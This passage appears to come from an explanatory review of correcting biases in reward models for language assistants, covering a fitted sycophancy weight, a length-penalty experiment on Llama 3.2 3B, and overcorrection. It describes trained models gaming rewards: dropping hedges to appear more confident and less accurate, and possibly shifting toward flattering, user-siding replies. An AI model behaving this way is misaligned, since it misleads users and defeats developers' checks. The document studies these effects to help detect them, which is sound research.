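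The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma 3's rankings was positive. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Gemma's positive weight could reflect a preference for sycophancy itself, or for something that tended to accompany it and that the other items did not capture.

Because the weight was visible, Gaebler and colleagues could replace it with a penalty. They then trained the models on the reply to each message that scored highest under the new reward. After training, the models' ratings of the same text depended less on whether users said they liked or disliked it. The training used poems and mathematical solutions, but the improvement also appeared on written arguments.

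The user's opinion still had some influence even under heavy penalties. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to grading errors. If the grader misses the flattery in a reply, no penalty on the sycophancy score will lower that reply's reward. A visible weight makes the reward easier to correct, but it doesn't help the grader recognise sycophancy.

Their results also suggest that developers can sometimes adjust one behaviour without affecting another much. For example, changing the weight on political lean had little effect on harmfulness. But the researchers selected replies from a fixed set, which gave the models far fewer chances to exploit weaknesses in the reward than reinforcement learning would.

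### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues give the main warning about such corrections in *Reward Bias Substitution*. After one bias is removed from a reward, training still pushes the assistant to score highly, so if the reward also favours some other irrelevant feature, the assistant can shift towards that feature instead.

In their clearest experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with a standard reward model and added a penalty for length:

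$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the reply, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (written answers) | 56% | 41% |

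The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only that test and the length of the replies would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

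The formula helps to explain the extra confidence. With $\lambda$ at 8, a six-token hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" lowers the reward by about half a point. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so deleting the hedge can raise the reward in two ways. This explains the fall in accuracy less well. The shorter answers may also have left the model less room for intermediate reasoning.

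The same thing could happen with emotional support. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 AI replies to people who had described a personal conflict on Reddit and been judged at fault by other users. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. Penalising length could therefore favour replies that take the person's side. In the training experiment, though, the length penalty did not significantly change how often the model gave in to users.

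A correction can also go too far. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that had cut the correlation between length and reward across a whole set of replies from 0.32 to 0.04. After the correction, the four most recent reward models favoured shorter replies among those answering the same question, which is the comparison that matters when choosing a reply. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the old one.

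Such problems are easy to miss because developers usually test a corrected reward on existing replies, while the trained assistant writes new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of replies can always distinguish a real correction from one that shifts or overcorrects the bias, even if the developer knows the true quality of every reply in the set. In the proof, the reward, the correction and the test replies stay the same, so the test scores do too, but changing the starting model changes the outcome.

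A review of 30 published attempts to correct biases in preference learning found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. Twelve showed that the trained model had improved overall but did not report enough about other unwanted features to rule out side effects.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward to train at least two different starting models, or to select among their replies, and then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting replies. For a supportive assistant, the checks should also cover behaviours likely to replace the ones the developer penalises. If a reward deducted points for phrases such as "That sounds incredibly hard", the assistant might switch to empty paraphrases, unnecessary questions or taking the person's side. Clinicians would need to read the new replies alongside the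 person's messages to see whether the assistant had understood more or had only changed its phrasing.
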